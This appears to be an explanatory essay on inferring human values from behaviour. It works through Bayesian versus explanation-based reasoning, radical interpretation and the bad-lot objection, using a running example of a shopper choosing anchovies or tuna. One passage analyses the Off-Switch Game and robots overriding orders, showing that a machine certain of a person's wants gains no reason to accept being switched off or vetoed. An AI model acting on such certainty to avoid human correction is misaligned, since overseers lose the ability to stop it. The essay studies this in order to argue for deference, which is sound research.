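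How many assumptions a machine would need is an open question. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong estimated that two bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but expected other pairs nearly as bad to take their place. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then read psychology papers and novels as people mean them, and use them to refine that idea.

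In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate them. Suppose somebody will pay £3 for chocolate with nuts and £1 for chocolate without. They will also pay £3 if they have just seen a high number and £1 if they have just seen a low one. People call the first a taste and the second a bias, but in both cases one fact about the situation changes the price they will pay. A machine that learned the difference from a few labelled cases might therefore get the next case wrong.

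Researchers already use such assumptions, sometimes without saying so. Some give people tasks with known rewards to estimate how reliably they choose, which assumes that people want those rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions a study that judged drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. That assumption is uncontroversial, but it did not come from watching the drivers.

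### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers reached a similar position decades earlier, when they asked how anyone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in any circumstances, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how far those facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires, and by what principles. Someone in this position has more information than Christiano's learner, because they also know the state of every particle in Karl's brain.

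Lewis proposed six principles, two of which bear directly on values. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that each action has the highest expected value for him among those available. The Principle of Charity, which Lewis took from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Davidson's version was that an interpreter should try to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

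Taken literally, this would make everyone agree with the interpreter, so Lewis allowed for differences in experience. Karl's desires should be those that the interpreter's basic values would lead to, given Karl's beliefs, but only roughly, because upbringing can change basic values too. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

Both principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they count against many of the explanations that simplicity could not exclude. Rationalization counts against the two explanations in which the salad eater seeks out the lower reward. Charity counts against explanations in which the person wants nothing, or wants only to eat salad at home and cake at parties for no further reason.

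But the principles can conflict. The health-seeker has desires that most interpreters would recognise, but breaks the Rationalization Principle at every party. Somebody who cares about health at home and about enjoying themselves in company satisfies it in both settings. A strict dieter and a keen party-goer might both interpret the salad eater charitably and still disagree about which of these two people the salad eater is. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes the general objection to charity that interpreters with different desires and evidence will interpret the same person differently.

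Lewis accepted that some cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, have no single answer. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. This is a statement of belief, which he called a credo, rather than an argument.

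Other difficulties have nothing to do with weak will. Lewis and Davidson hoped to use decision theory to work out a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that Richard Jeffrey's theory, which they relied on, fixes only the product of how probable a person thinks something is and how much they value it. A probability of 0.2 and a value of 10 have the same product as a probability of 0.4 and a value of 5. Even if a person's preferences are perfectly consistent, an interpreter may be unable to tell which of two things they think more likely.

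Other decision theories avoid this problem but have drawbacks. Leonard Savage's theory requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which claims a person is more confident in, and an interpreter can't determine these from the person's behaviour.

### Charity as part of a good explanation

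A defender of the explanatory view could reply that Armstrong and Mindermann have shown only that simplicity is not enough to make an explanation good. "They eat cake at parties because they want to do what they do" is as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. An explanation of a person should also mention goals that a person might have, and a believable way for those goals to lead to action. On this view, charity is part of what makes an explanation of a person good, so a learner that infers the best explanation already uses it.

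This reply deals well with the degenerate pairs, because they only restate the behaviour. It has more trouble with the reversed pair, which has a definite goal and covers every meal. One could object that nobody reliably picks what they like least, but we know this from interpreting other people charitably, and the reversed interpretation of all of them would fit their behaviour equally well. Evolution can't settle the matter either, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and both interpretations predict the same actions.

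Looking inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand, but whose opponent, Bob, is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls instead of folding, either because she wants Bob's money or because she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win. If the process in her head estimates her chances from the cards and she calls because her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confidence and she calls because her chances are bad, she wants Bob. The mechanism differs even though the action is the same, so there is a reason besides charity to prefer an explanation that gets the mechanism right. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the observer knows what each part of the process represents, which is hard to establish in a brain.

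A related objection from a reader called Veedrac prompted Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac argued that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas people are physical beings who really do like some things more than others. Someone can put temperatures on a scale where bigger numbers mean colder, and simplicity won't show which scale to use, but fire is still hotter than ice. Similarly, the freedom to reverse R and p together may be a fact about the notation rather than the person.

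Armstrong replied that having preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about someone in this sense. People make the interpretation easily because evolution equipped them to see others as like themselves. "Thor is angry" feels like a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism only to a listener who already has the machinery for understanding anger. An AI without it could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are perfectly rational. Veedrac's analogy shows that a quantity can be real even if its scale is arbitrary, but it doesn't show how to find the quantity. People can check a temperature scale against fire and ice, but any such check for values has to start from cases where somebody already knows what a person likes.

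Lewis's view lies between these two. He thought the principles of interpretation are part of what people mean by "belief" and "desire". On that view, a machine that attributed the reversed values to the salad eater would be misusing the word "desire" rather than offering a rival theory of what they want. This is the explanatory view's best justification for charity, because an explanation then has to be charitable to be about desires at all. But programmers would still have to give the machine the concept of desire, since it could predict every meal without it.

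Lewis later argued, in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for Karl's kind as a whole. A faulty pocket calculator may store a number and fail to use it properly, but we know the number is there because of what the same internal state does in other calculators of that model. Similarly, an internal state that leads most people to look after their health might be a desire for health in the salad eater too, even if it has no effect at parties.

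Requiring one planner for everybody also rules out the explanation that everyone wants nothing, since people with the same empty reward function would all have to behave alike. The greedy planner is still possible, because each person can have their own reward for doing what they do, and so is the reversal of any scheme that fits. Comparing people therefore narrows the choice, but the learner still needs to be given the assumption that people generally try to get what they want.

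## Whether being a good explanation adds anything to being probable

A learner can include in its priors the assumption that people generally try to get what they want. Explanations that involve mistakes then start out less probable, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to update on the evidence. Some defenders of inference to the best explanation go further and depart from the Bayesian view. They think a good explanation deserves more credence than Bayes' rule gives it, because it is a good explanation.

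### Ben's can, with numbers

Suppose that before Ben reaches the shelf, a machine assigns a 10% probability to his wanting anchovies, 18% to his wanting tuna but misreading the label, and 72% to his wanting tuna and reading the label correctly. Suppose also that someone who wants anchovies, or mistakes them for tuna, takes the anchovies 90% of the time, while someone who wants tuna and reads the label correctly takes them by accident 5% of the time. Ben takes the anchovies.

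| Explanation | Prior | Chance of taking the anchovies | Prior × chance | Bayes' rule | With a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants anchovies | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 31% | 49% |
| Wants tuna, misread the label | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 56% | 42% |
| Wants tuna, read the label, picked up the wrong can | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 13% | 9% |

Bayes' rule divides each product by their total, 0.288. For the last column, the machine adds 0.1 to the product for "wants anchovies", because that explanation needs no mistake, and then divides each product by the new total, 0.388. This bonus reverses the order of the top two explanations.

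In general, the rule is

P_new(H) = [P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus(H)] / (the same sum added up over all the hypotheses)

When the bonus is zero, this rule is the same as Bayes' rule. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen came up with the version that includes a bonus in 1989 in order to attack it, and the philosopher Igor Douven has since defended it.

The priors in the table already account for how often people misread labels, since they imply that a fifth of shoppers who want tuna will do so. One worry about giving a bonus to explanations that need no mistake is that it penalises the misreading a second time.

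### Bets that lose for certain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen argued that any such rule either always agrees with Bayes' rule, and so is redundant, or leads anyone who follows it to accept a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a series a dynamic Dutch book, and van Fraassen took the argument from David Lewis.

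A bookmaker who knows the machine's rule could do this to it in the shop, using tickets that pay £100 if Ben wants anchovies:

1. Before Ben chooses, the bookmaker buys one of these tickets from the machine for £31.25, and they agree to cancel the sale if Ben leaves the anchovies on the shelf. The machine thinks this is fair, because by its current probabilities 31.25% of the cases in which Ben takes the can are cases in which he wants anchovies.
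2. The bookmaker also sells the machine, for £5.10, a ticket that pays £17.72 if Ben takes the can. The machine gives that a probability of 28.8%, so this price is fair too.
3. If Ben takes the can, the machine applies its bonus and now thinks there is a 48.97% chance that he wants anchovies. It buys back the first ticket for £48.97.

If Ben takes the can, the machine loses £17.72 on the first ticket and wins £17.72 on the second. If he doesn't, the first sale is called off and the second ticket pays nothing. Either way, the machine is down the £5.10 it paid, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about Ben to profit.

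The philosophers Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (Douven 2020) compares the loss to a restaurant bill, which diners also foresee and could avoid by cooking at home, but pay because they get something in return. Douven also argued in 1999 that we should judge a rule for changing beliefs together with the decision rules that go with it. For example, a machine that looks ahead could refuse the last bet.

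The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends Bayes' rule, thinks that looking ahead doesn't help. Once the machine assigns a 49% probability to Ben wanting anchovies, a £48 ticket is worth buying according to its own probabilities, whatever it has already lost. But Pettigrew agrees that the Dutch book is a weak argument on its own, since few machines will meet this bookmaker. He relies more on a theorem about ordinary decisions. Suppose someone is about to learn something and will then choose whichever option looks best. Their present probabilities imply that, on average, they will choose at least as well if they update by Bayes' rule as by any other rule. A similar theorem holds for the accuracy of their beliefs.

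Douven objects that these theorems concern only the accuracy people expect, judged by the beliefs they are about to give up, whereas people care about how accurate they actually turn out to be. Pettigrew replies that someone choosing a painkiller also cares about actual pain, but goes by expected pain because nothing better is available.

### Getting to the truth faster

Douven thinks that favoring the best explanation has drawbacks but lets people learn faster. He simulated a coin whose probability of landing heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, all equally likely at the start. For each bias, he generated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. One learner used Bayes' rule. The other added a bonus of 0.05 after every toss to whichever bias was closest to the frequency of heads so far. Douven recorded when each learner first gave the true bias a probability above 90%.

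The learner with the bonus usually got there sooner. Its most common arrival time was around the 100th toss for every bias he plotted, while for Bayes' rule it was well after that for most biases. But the bonus also sometimes misled the learner, because the best explanation of a short run of tosses is often false. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads exactly five times only about 25% of the time, so about 75% of the time the tenth bonus goes at least partly to the wrong bias. Averaged over all the tosses, the bonus learner's beliefs were somewhat less accurate for most biases, though the differences were not statistically significant.

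Pettigrew doesn't think this speed counts for much. He imagines a learner that changes nothing for ten tosses, then becomes permanently certain that the coin's bias equals the frequency of heads so far. If it ever finds the truth, it does so at the tenth toss, so it beats both of Douven's learners on speed. But with a fair coin, it would be wrong forever about three times in four. In other simulations, Douven found that the learner with the bonus was the more accurate of the two most of the time. Pettigrew points out that its losses were much larger than its wins, so Bayes' rule was still more accurate on average.

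Douven's best case for the bonus comes from a simulation in which speed saves lives. Doctors in an intensive care unit get one test result per unit of time and have to work out which of eleven conditions a patient has. The patient's risk of dying rises while the doctor waits or if the doctor gives the wrong treatment, and falls with the right one. Each doctor acts on reaching 90% confidence, a threshold Douven based on research into how physicians decide. Of the 200 doctors he started with, 50 used Bayes' rule and the rest used one of three rules that reward explanation. Each treated 100 patients, and the half who kept the most patients alive went on to the next generation, each with a copy. After 100 generations, no Bayesians were left in any of the 100 separate runs. Most of the survivors used the same kind of bonus as in the coin experiment.

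The 90% threshold may explain much of this. Pettigrew objects that players in a similar game have to declare an answer at 90% confidence, when a Bayesian free to choose would declare at 50%, because a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. Likewise, a Bayesian doctor whose patient was deteriorating quickly would treat at 70% if waiting were more dangerous, but Douven's doctors had to wait until 90%. A bonus that gets them to the threshold sooner would help them even if it had nothing to do with explanation.

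The size of the bonus matters too. Douven's simulated doctors started with bonuses of up to 0.25, and those using the simple bonus rule nearly died out before the survivors' bonuses settled at about 0.01. The simulation could select for that value because the correct diagnosis was available for every patient. Someone tuning a bonus for explanations of people's choices would need many cases in which they already knew what people valued.

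### Whether explanation is evidence

William Roche and Elliott Sober make a more direct attack. They argued in 2013 that explanation is irrelevant as evidence. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, put the thesis like this. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and X the claim that H would explain O if both were true. Then

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O)

Once we know O, learning that H would explain it does not change the probability of H. In an example from Roche and Sober (2019), a large random sample shows what share of people who got lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked heavily before 50. If Joe got lung cancer after 50, that share is the probability that he had been a heavy smoker. Learning that smoking causes cancer, and so would explain Joe's cancer, is no reason to raise that probability. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both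 smoke and get cancer. If he had been right, smoking would not explain Joe's cancer, but the share of smokers among people with cancer would be the same.

The same goes for Ben if the machine has good records. If 31% of shoppers like him who take anchovies want them, the machine should keep its estimate that he wants them at 31%, no matter how well wanting them would explain his choice.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accept the thesis for cases like these, where people know the frequencies. But in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, they argue that explanation can still matter by making a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence comes in. In their example, Tom and Sally draw coloured "x-spheres" and agree about the chance of each colour, but only Sally knows why the colours have to be balanced. An odd run of draws should change Tom's estimate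 more than hers. Similarly, a machine that has learned that Ben eats fish on Fridays for religious reasons should adjust its estimate less after one Friday without fish than a machine that has only counted how often he eats it on Fridays.

This is a benefit of having explanations, but a Bayesian learner gets it without giving good explanations a bonus, by including the religious reason among its hypotheses. A missed Friday is then more likely to mean that Ben was ill than that his habits have changed.

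Learning about explanations can also change a probability directly. Suppose the machine finds out that Ben did read the label. This rules out the misreading explanation and raises the probability that he wants anchovies from 31% to 71%. Roche and Sober could reply that the machine has learned an ordinary fact about Ben, which Bayes' rule handles like any other. They hold that the background opinions that give explanation its force are not special. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, thinks this is a false choice, because an explanation can support a hypothesis in its own right even if the amount of support depends on our other beliefs. Lange also argues that nobody could be an observer at all without some opinions about what explains what. For a value learner, the two sides would give much the same advice, because both want the machine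 to know how Ben's wishes lead to his choices.

### Explanation as a guide to priors

Peter Lipton, Samir Okasha and Finnur Dellsén have defended versions of a compromise in which people use explanatory considerations to estimate the priors and likelihoods that go into Bayes' rule, especially when they would otherwise be guessing.

In Ben's case the compromise can give the same answer as the bonus. If the machine had started with 19% for wanting anchovies, 16.2% for misreading and 64.8% for reading correctly, Bayes' rule alone would have led it to 49%, 42% and 9%. No bookmaker could exploit it, because its priors would have favored mistake-free explanations from the start. But it can't switch to these priors just because they produce the preferred answer. If the original 10% came from sales records, raising it to 19% means ignoring the records. If the 10% was a guess, the belief that people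 seldom make mistakes is a good reason to guess differently. Most of what a machine would need to learn about people's values is closer to the second case, since shops don't record why customers wanted things.

It is harder to say exactly what the compromise requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour who thinks explanation has nothing to do with evidence but happens to give the best explanations even higher priors than you do. By ordinary Bayesian standards, his priors are as good as anyone's. It is unclear whether he should lower them to match yours, raise them further, or leave them alone. Jonathan Weisberg answers that there is one correct set of priors and that explanatory considerations help determine it, but he admits that he can't yet say how.

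Cabrera suggests going through the explanatory virtues one at a time. Some go with higher probability. A hypothesis that fits badly with what we know is just one with a low prior, and needing fewer extra assumptions helps because adding a claim to a hypothesis can't make it more probable. But precision, scope and a detailed mechanism all make a hypothesis say more, which gives it more ways to be false. "Ben is making puttanesca from his grandmother's recipe" gives more of the mechanism than "Ben is making puttanesca", but it can't be more probable. Van Fraassen objected more generally that better explanations are more informative and so less likely to be true. This objection works when one explanation is the other with something added, but it has little bearing on rivals such as "wants anchovies" and "misread the label", where neither contains the other.

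Scope can also earn its keep through the likelihood. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, break Bayes' rule into parts that correspond to different virtues. One part measures how well an explanation predicts each fact separately. Another, which they call co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | H) / (P(x₁ | H) × … × P(xₙ | H)) ]

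Suppose two explanations of Ben's shopping each give a 20% probability to his buying anchovies and a 20% probability to his buying capers. If he picks items independently, he buys both 4% of the time. If he shops for recipes, he might buy both 15% of the time. Buying both is then 3.75 times as probable on the recipe explanation, though neither item alone would be evidence for it. In this case, a Bayesian learner favours the explanation that connects the two purchases without giving it extra probability for being a good explanation.

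Most of what is useful in the explanatory virtues therefore seems to fit inside Bayes' rule. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) goes further and treats explanatory reasoning as a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. These strategies can be much less demanding when the aim is to decide which theory to investigate next than when it is to become confident that a theory is true. On this view, a machine could use explanation loosely to decide what to ask Ben about, but should be much stricter before acting on the answer it expects. None of this helps where the virtues give no guidance, as when simplicity does not favor a person's actual values over the reverse of those values.

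### What it costs to accept one explanation

Apart from the bonus, the two views differ as they did with the student and the food trucks. A learner using the textbook rule accepts the leading explanation, while a Bayesian learner keeps all the explanations.

Suppose Ben asks the machine to fetch him another can of the fish he came for. The right can is worth 5 to him and the wrong one −10. The machine can also ask him which he meant, which annoys him enough to cost 1. By Bayes' rule there is a 68.75% chance that he wants tuna, so the expected values are

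- fetch tuna: 0.6875 × 5 − 0.3125 × 10 = 0.31
- fetch anchovies: 0.3125 × 5 − 0.6875 × 10 = −5.31
- ask first: 5 − 1 = 4

The Bayesian helper asks. A helper that accepts the leading explanation, "wants tuna and misread the label", calculates that fetching tuna is worth 5 and asking is worth 4, so it fetches tuna without asking. On average, this leaves Ben 3.69 worse off than asking would.

The bonus does no harm here as long as the machine keeps its probabilities. With the bonus, it gives anchovies 49% and tuna 51%, so it is even less sure what to fetch, and it asks. If it uses the bonus and also accepts the leading explanation, it brings anchovies, which has an expected value of −5.31 under the Bayesian probabilities.

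Requiring the leading explanation to be good enough doesn't solve the problem. With these payoffs, the machine should fetch a can unasked only if it is more than 93% sure. But if fetching the wrong can lowered Ben's payoff by 1 instead of 10, 83% would be enough. No single standard of "good enough" suits both cases, so the machine still has to keep its probabilities to choose which standard to apply.

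Accepting the leading explanation also makes the answer depend on how the explanations are listed. With the bonus, "wants anchovies" leads the list of three at 49%. If the list had only two entries, "wants anchovies" and "wants tuna", tuna would lead at 51%, and the machine would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Cabrera credits the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga with a general version of this problem, in which a rule for full belief allows contradictory conclusions when people consider explanations at different levels.

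A machine that is certain what somebody wants also has no reason to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Let U be what the action is worth to the human, with switching off worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, the robot gains this much by deferring:

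E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E[…] means the expected value. This is never negative, and it is zero when the robot is sure of U.

If the machine plans to fetch Ben some tuna and lets him veto the plan, he will allow it in the 68.75% of cases where he wants tuna and stop it in the rest. The expected value is 0.6875 × 5 = 3.44, compared with 0.31 if the machine goes ahead without giving him a veto. If the machine has instead accepted that he wants tuna, it calculates an expected value of 5 with or without the veto.

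The difference grows if Ben sometimes gives the wrong answer, whichever fish he wants. With the Bayesian probabilities, letting him decide is still better than going ahead as long as he is wrong less than about 48% of the time. For the machine that is already certain, a 1% chance of error is enough to make going ahead better. This is a problem because that machine's leading explanation is that Ben makes mistakes.

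Milli and colleagues, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows orders literally. For example, a robot that knew Ben often misread labels could sensibly query his order for anchovies. But this advantage can disappear when the robot is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are, and the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Considering several explanations is one way to do that, because the robot then overrules a person only when the order would be a mistake under nearly all the explanations it takes seriously.

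### How people weigh explanations

People don't seem to follow Bayes' rule strictly when they judge explanations. Douven describes studies of jurors by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, in which participants were more inclined to convict when they heard the evidence in an order that made it easy to build a story of the crime.

Douven and Jonah Schupbach tested this more exactly in 2015. They showed each participant two urns of 40 balls. Urn A had 30 black and 10 white, and urn B had 15 black and 25 white. An experimenter tossed a coin, out of sight, to choose an urn and then drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each ball, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how likely it was that the experimenter had chosen urn A. They had all the information needed to calculate that probability with Bayes' rule. The two urns start out equally likely, and the first ball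 has a 75% chance of being black if it comes from A and a 37.5% chance if it comes from B, so a black first ball should raise the probability of A from 50% to 67%.

People's ratings of the explanations helped a good deal in predicting their answers. Douven and Schupbach compared three statistical models, of which the best used the correct probabilities together with the difference between the two ratings, and the worst used only the probabilities. If people were good Bayesians, the correct probabilities would predict their answers and the ratings would add nothing.

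They then replaced the participants' ratings with formulas for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. One, due to Karl Popper, is

[P(E | H) − P(E)] / [P(E | H) + P(E)]

This also improved the predictions. But formulas like Popper's don't reward the same thing as the bonus in Ben's case. "Wants anchovies" and "misread the label" both give his choice a probability of 90%, so both score 0.52, and a learner that used this score as its bonus would still rank misreading first. Evidence that people reward explanatory power therefore isn't evidence that they prefer explanations that don't involve a mistake.

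When Douven reanalysed the urn data, he found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. This doesn't show that they did better than Bayes' rule. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people in this kind of experiment often adjust their probabilities too little in response to evidence, and favouring the better explanation could have corrected for that. A machine that calculates the probabilities properly wouldn't need this correction.

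A preference for simple explanations can make people's judgments of probability worse. In experiments that Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants diagnosed sick aliens whose two symptoms might come from one disease or two. When participants had to weigh simplicity against how common the diseases were, they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred two diseases to one. Those who chose a single disease for its simplicity when it was the less likely diagnosis also tended to misremember that disease as more common than it was.

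Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe results from this kind of experiment as fitting a constant penalty for complicated explanations, whatever the data. Since they work with logarithms, a constant penalty is equivalent to a lower prior. If the penalty were a factor of four, for example, people would prefer two diseases only when the evidence made them more than four times as probable as one. So these participants may have been combining evidence in a roughly Bayesian way, but with a prior that the statistics they were given didn't support. Lombrozo found that people stopped preferring the simple explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured the complicated one. People seem to rely on simplicity mostly when they are unsure of the numbers, which is also when they should under Lipton's compromise. Whether this helps them depends on how often the simple explanation is true, which a doctor can look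 up for diseases much more easily than anyone can for motives.

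## Whether the person's real goal is among the explanations considered

All the rules for weighing explanations start from a list that somebody has drawn up. For Ben's can of anchovies, the list had three entries: he wants anchovies, he misread the label on what he thought was tuna, or he picked up the wrong can. If Ben hates anchovies, read the label correctly, and was shopping for a neighbour, the machine still divides 100% of the probability among three false explanations.

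More evidence can make this worse, as with the walker who turned left out of habit. Suppose Ben buys anchovies for the neighbour every week. With the earlier numbers and an independent chance of misreading the label on each trip, the machine assigns a 99% probability after five trips to Ben liking anchovies, because that is by far the best explanation on its list.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen made this objection to inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). The method compares only the explanations people have come up with, so, as he wrote in a line Dellsén quotes, "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot".

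*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén, 2017) adapts an example from van Fraassen. Somebody hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations (an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life) but not of a mouse. The prank is the best of the three, so under the textbook rule they should believe it.

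Van Fraassen's general point is that nobody should think the best explanation in a set X more likely true than not unless they already think that X probably contains the truth. In symbols,

P(the best explanation in X is true) ≤ P(X contains the true explanation)

If there is only a 40% chance that the truth is on the list, no explanation on it deserves more than 40% confidence, however far ahead of the others it is. Van Fraassen also thought that this chance was usually low. There are probably many unformulated theories that would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. These theories conflict, so most of them are false, and he claimed to know nothing that would set our best theory apart from the rest. That last claim is doubtful in Ben's case, since a machine may know that most people who buy fish mean to eat it.

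The objection applies to Bayesian learners too. Bayes' rule divides by a total taken over the listed hypotheses, so their probabilities add up to 1 whether or not any of them is true. Giving good explanations a bonus doesn't help because, as Dellsén points out, nobody can give it to an explanation they haven't formulated. In inverse reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are the reward functions that the chosen features can express. If a taxi driver takes the river road for the view, but the model has features only for types of road and turn, the learner will conclude that the driver likes that type of road.

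### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity. All three theories were false, and arguably none explained heredity as well as the chromosome theory of Boveri and Sutton, which nobody formulated until the early twentieth century. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

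His cases show that able people can miss the right explanation for decades, but not how often this happens. Motives are also more familiar than chromosomes, and anyone who has lived among people could list most of the reasons for buying a can of fish. They probably couldn't list most of the reasons people would have for welcoming or fearing a technology that doesn't exist yet. And while biologists eventually found out that their list was incomplete, a machine might never find out about Ben's neighbour.

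Some defenders of inference to the best explanation reply that background knowledge makes a bad lot unlikely, because people use it to rule out hopeless candidates before comparing the rest. Lipton added that ranking theories reliably requires background theories that are largely true. He argued that because scientists arrived at those background theories by the same process of proposing and ranking, people who are good at ranking theories must also be good at proposing them.

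Dellsén replies that people can rank theories well by the evidence they have even when their background theories are false. Geologists long preferred fixed continents to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the geophysics of the time implied that continents couldn't move as fast as Wegener needed. They weighed their evidence properly but remained wrong until new evidence arrived in the 1950s and 1960s. Cabrera gives the similar case of Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles, which most physicists rejected for about twenty years because only waves seemed able to explain interference. Cabrera takes this to show only that such reasoning is fallible, since any method will fail if the background beliefs are bad enough. For a value learner, it means that the list of goals can be only as good as its designers' knowledge of people, so designers who had only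 ever shopped for themselves might leave out the goal of shopping for a neighbour.

Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that the objection wrongly faults the method of inference for a bad list of explanations. Anyone who reasons "if p then q; p; therefore q" from false premises will probably reach a false conclusion, but logicians don't count that against the form of the argument, which they judge by whether true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Similarly, Schupbach says, we should judge inference to the best explanation by how it performs when the list is good.

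Dellsén answers that the explanations on the list are not premises. In the mouse example, the premises are that there was scratching and that the prank is the best explanation anyone has considered. Both are true, yet the conclusion is improbable, which can't happen when we infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the method. For value learning, it hardly matters whether the list or the inference is at fault, because Ben will judge the machine by the fish it brings him, and that depends on both.

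### Adding "none of these"

Adding "none of these" to the list of candidate explanations ensures that the list contains a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which attributes a similar proposal to Lipton, objects that this new candidate has almost no content. It makes no definite predictions, so it will rank very low as an explanation, if anyone can rank it at all.

Dellsén illustrates this with somebody who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "There was a burglary" explains all of this and "there was no burglary" explains none of it. But any explanation, including the prank in the mouse example, explains more than its own denial, so doing so is no sign that it is true. Lipton suggested comparing the two indirectly, on the grounds that if a more detailed version of an explanation is better than the denial, then so is the explanation itself.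 Dellsén replies that comparing "there was a burglary at such and such a time" with "there was no burglary" is no easier than the original comparison.

A Bayesian learner has the same problem. Suppose that before Ben reaches the shelf, the machine sets aside 10% for "none of these" and shrinks its other three probabilities in proportion. To use Bayes' rule, it also needs the probability that Ben will take the anchovies if none of the three explanations is right. If it puts this at 90%, "none of these" rises to 26% when he takes the can, but if it puts it at 5%, "none of these" falls to 2%. The machine has no good way to choose this probability, because it depends on goals that nobody has listed.

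Setting some probability aside can still make the machine more careful. In the earlier example, it should fetch Ben a can without asking only if it is more than 93% sure which fish he wants. If it always set aside 10% for explanations it hadn't considered, it would never be more than 90% sure, so it would ask. But it would keep asking however well it came to know him.

### Requiring the best to be good enough

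The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that we should accept the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory, and Lipton required it to be good enough. The mouse example shows why this is appealing, since an elaborate prank involving cheese is a poor explanation even if it beats the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence in 2018 that people rely on something like this rule in at least some contexts.

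But nobody has said precisely what makes an explanation good enough, and Dellsén doubts that a fixed standard would solve the problem. Scientists who accepted theories that later proved false must have thought those theories were good enough at the time. Likewise, "Ben likes anchovies" would pass any reasonable standard.

Dellsén proposes that an explanation becomes acceptable over time, which he calls explanatory consolidation. Evidence for it accumulates, making it less plausible that any alternative could explain everything equally well, and people keep trying and failing to think of a better one. In Ben's case, this suggests that five identical shopping trips are less useful evidence than one trip and one dinner at which he picks the anchovies off his pizza. It also means that a person or program has to keep looking for other explanations after finding a good one.

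### Robots that notice when nothing fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a numerical test of whether its best explanation was good enough. Researchers usually fix the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann formula in advance, but this robot estimates the parameter, written β in the paper, along with the person's goals.

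As in the taxi-driver model, the robot describes a path x by a few weighted features Φ(x), such as how far the cup is from the table. Here the weights θ represent how much the person minds each feature, and

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where the sum is over the paths x′ that the person could have chosen. The researchers kept the overall size of θ fixed, because doubling θ and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged. If some set of weights makes the person's path a sensible choice, the robot infers a high β for those weights. If the path looks like a bad choice under every set of weights, β comes out low for all of them. When β is 0, every path is equally probable whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from the path and keeps its prior. This works like a "none of these" that does make a prediction, which is that the person's choices will look random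 in terms of the listed features.

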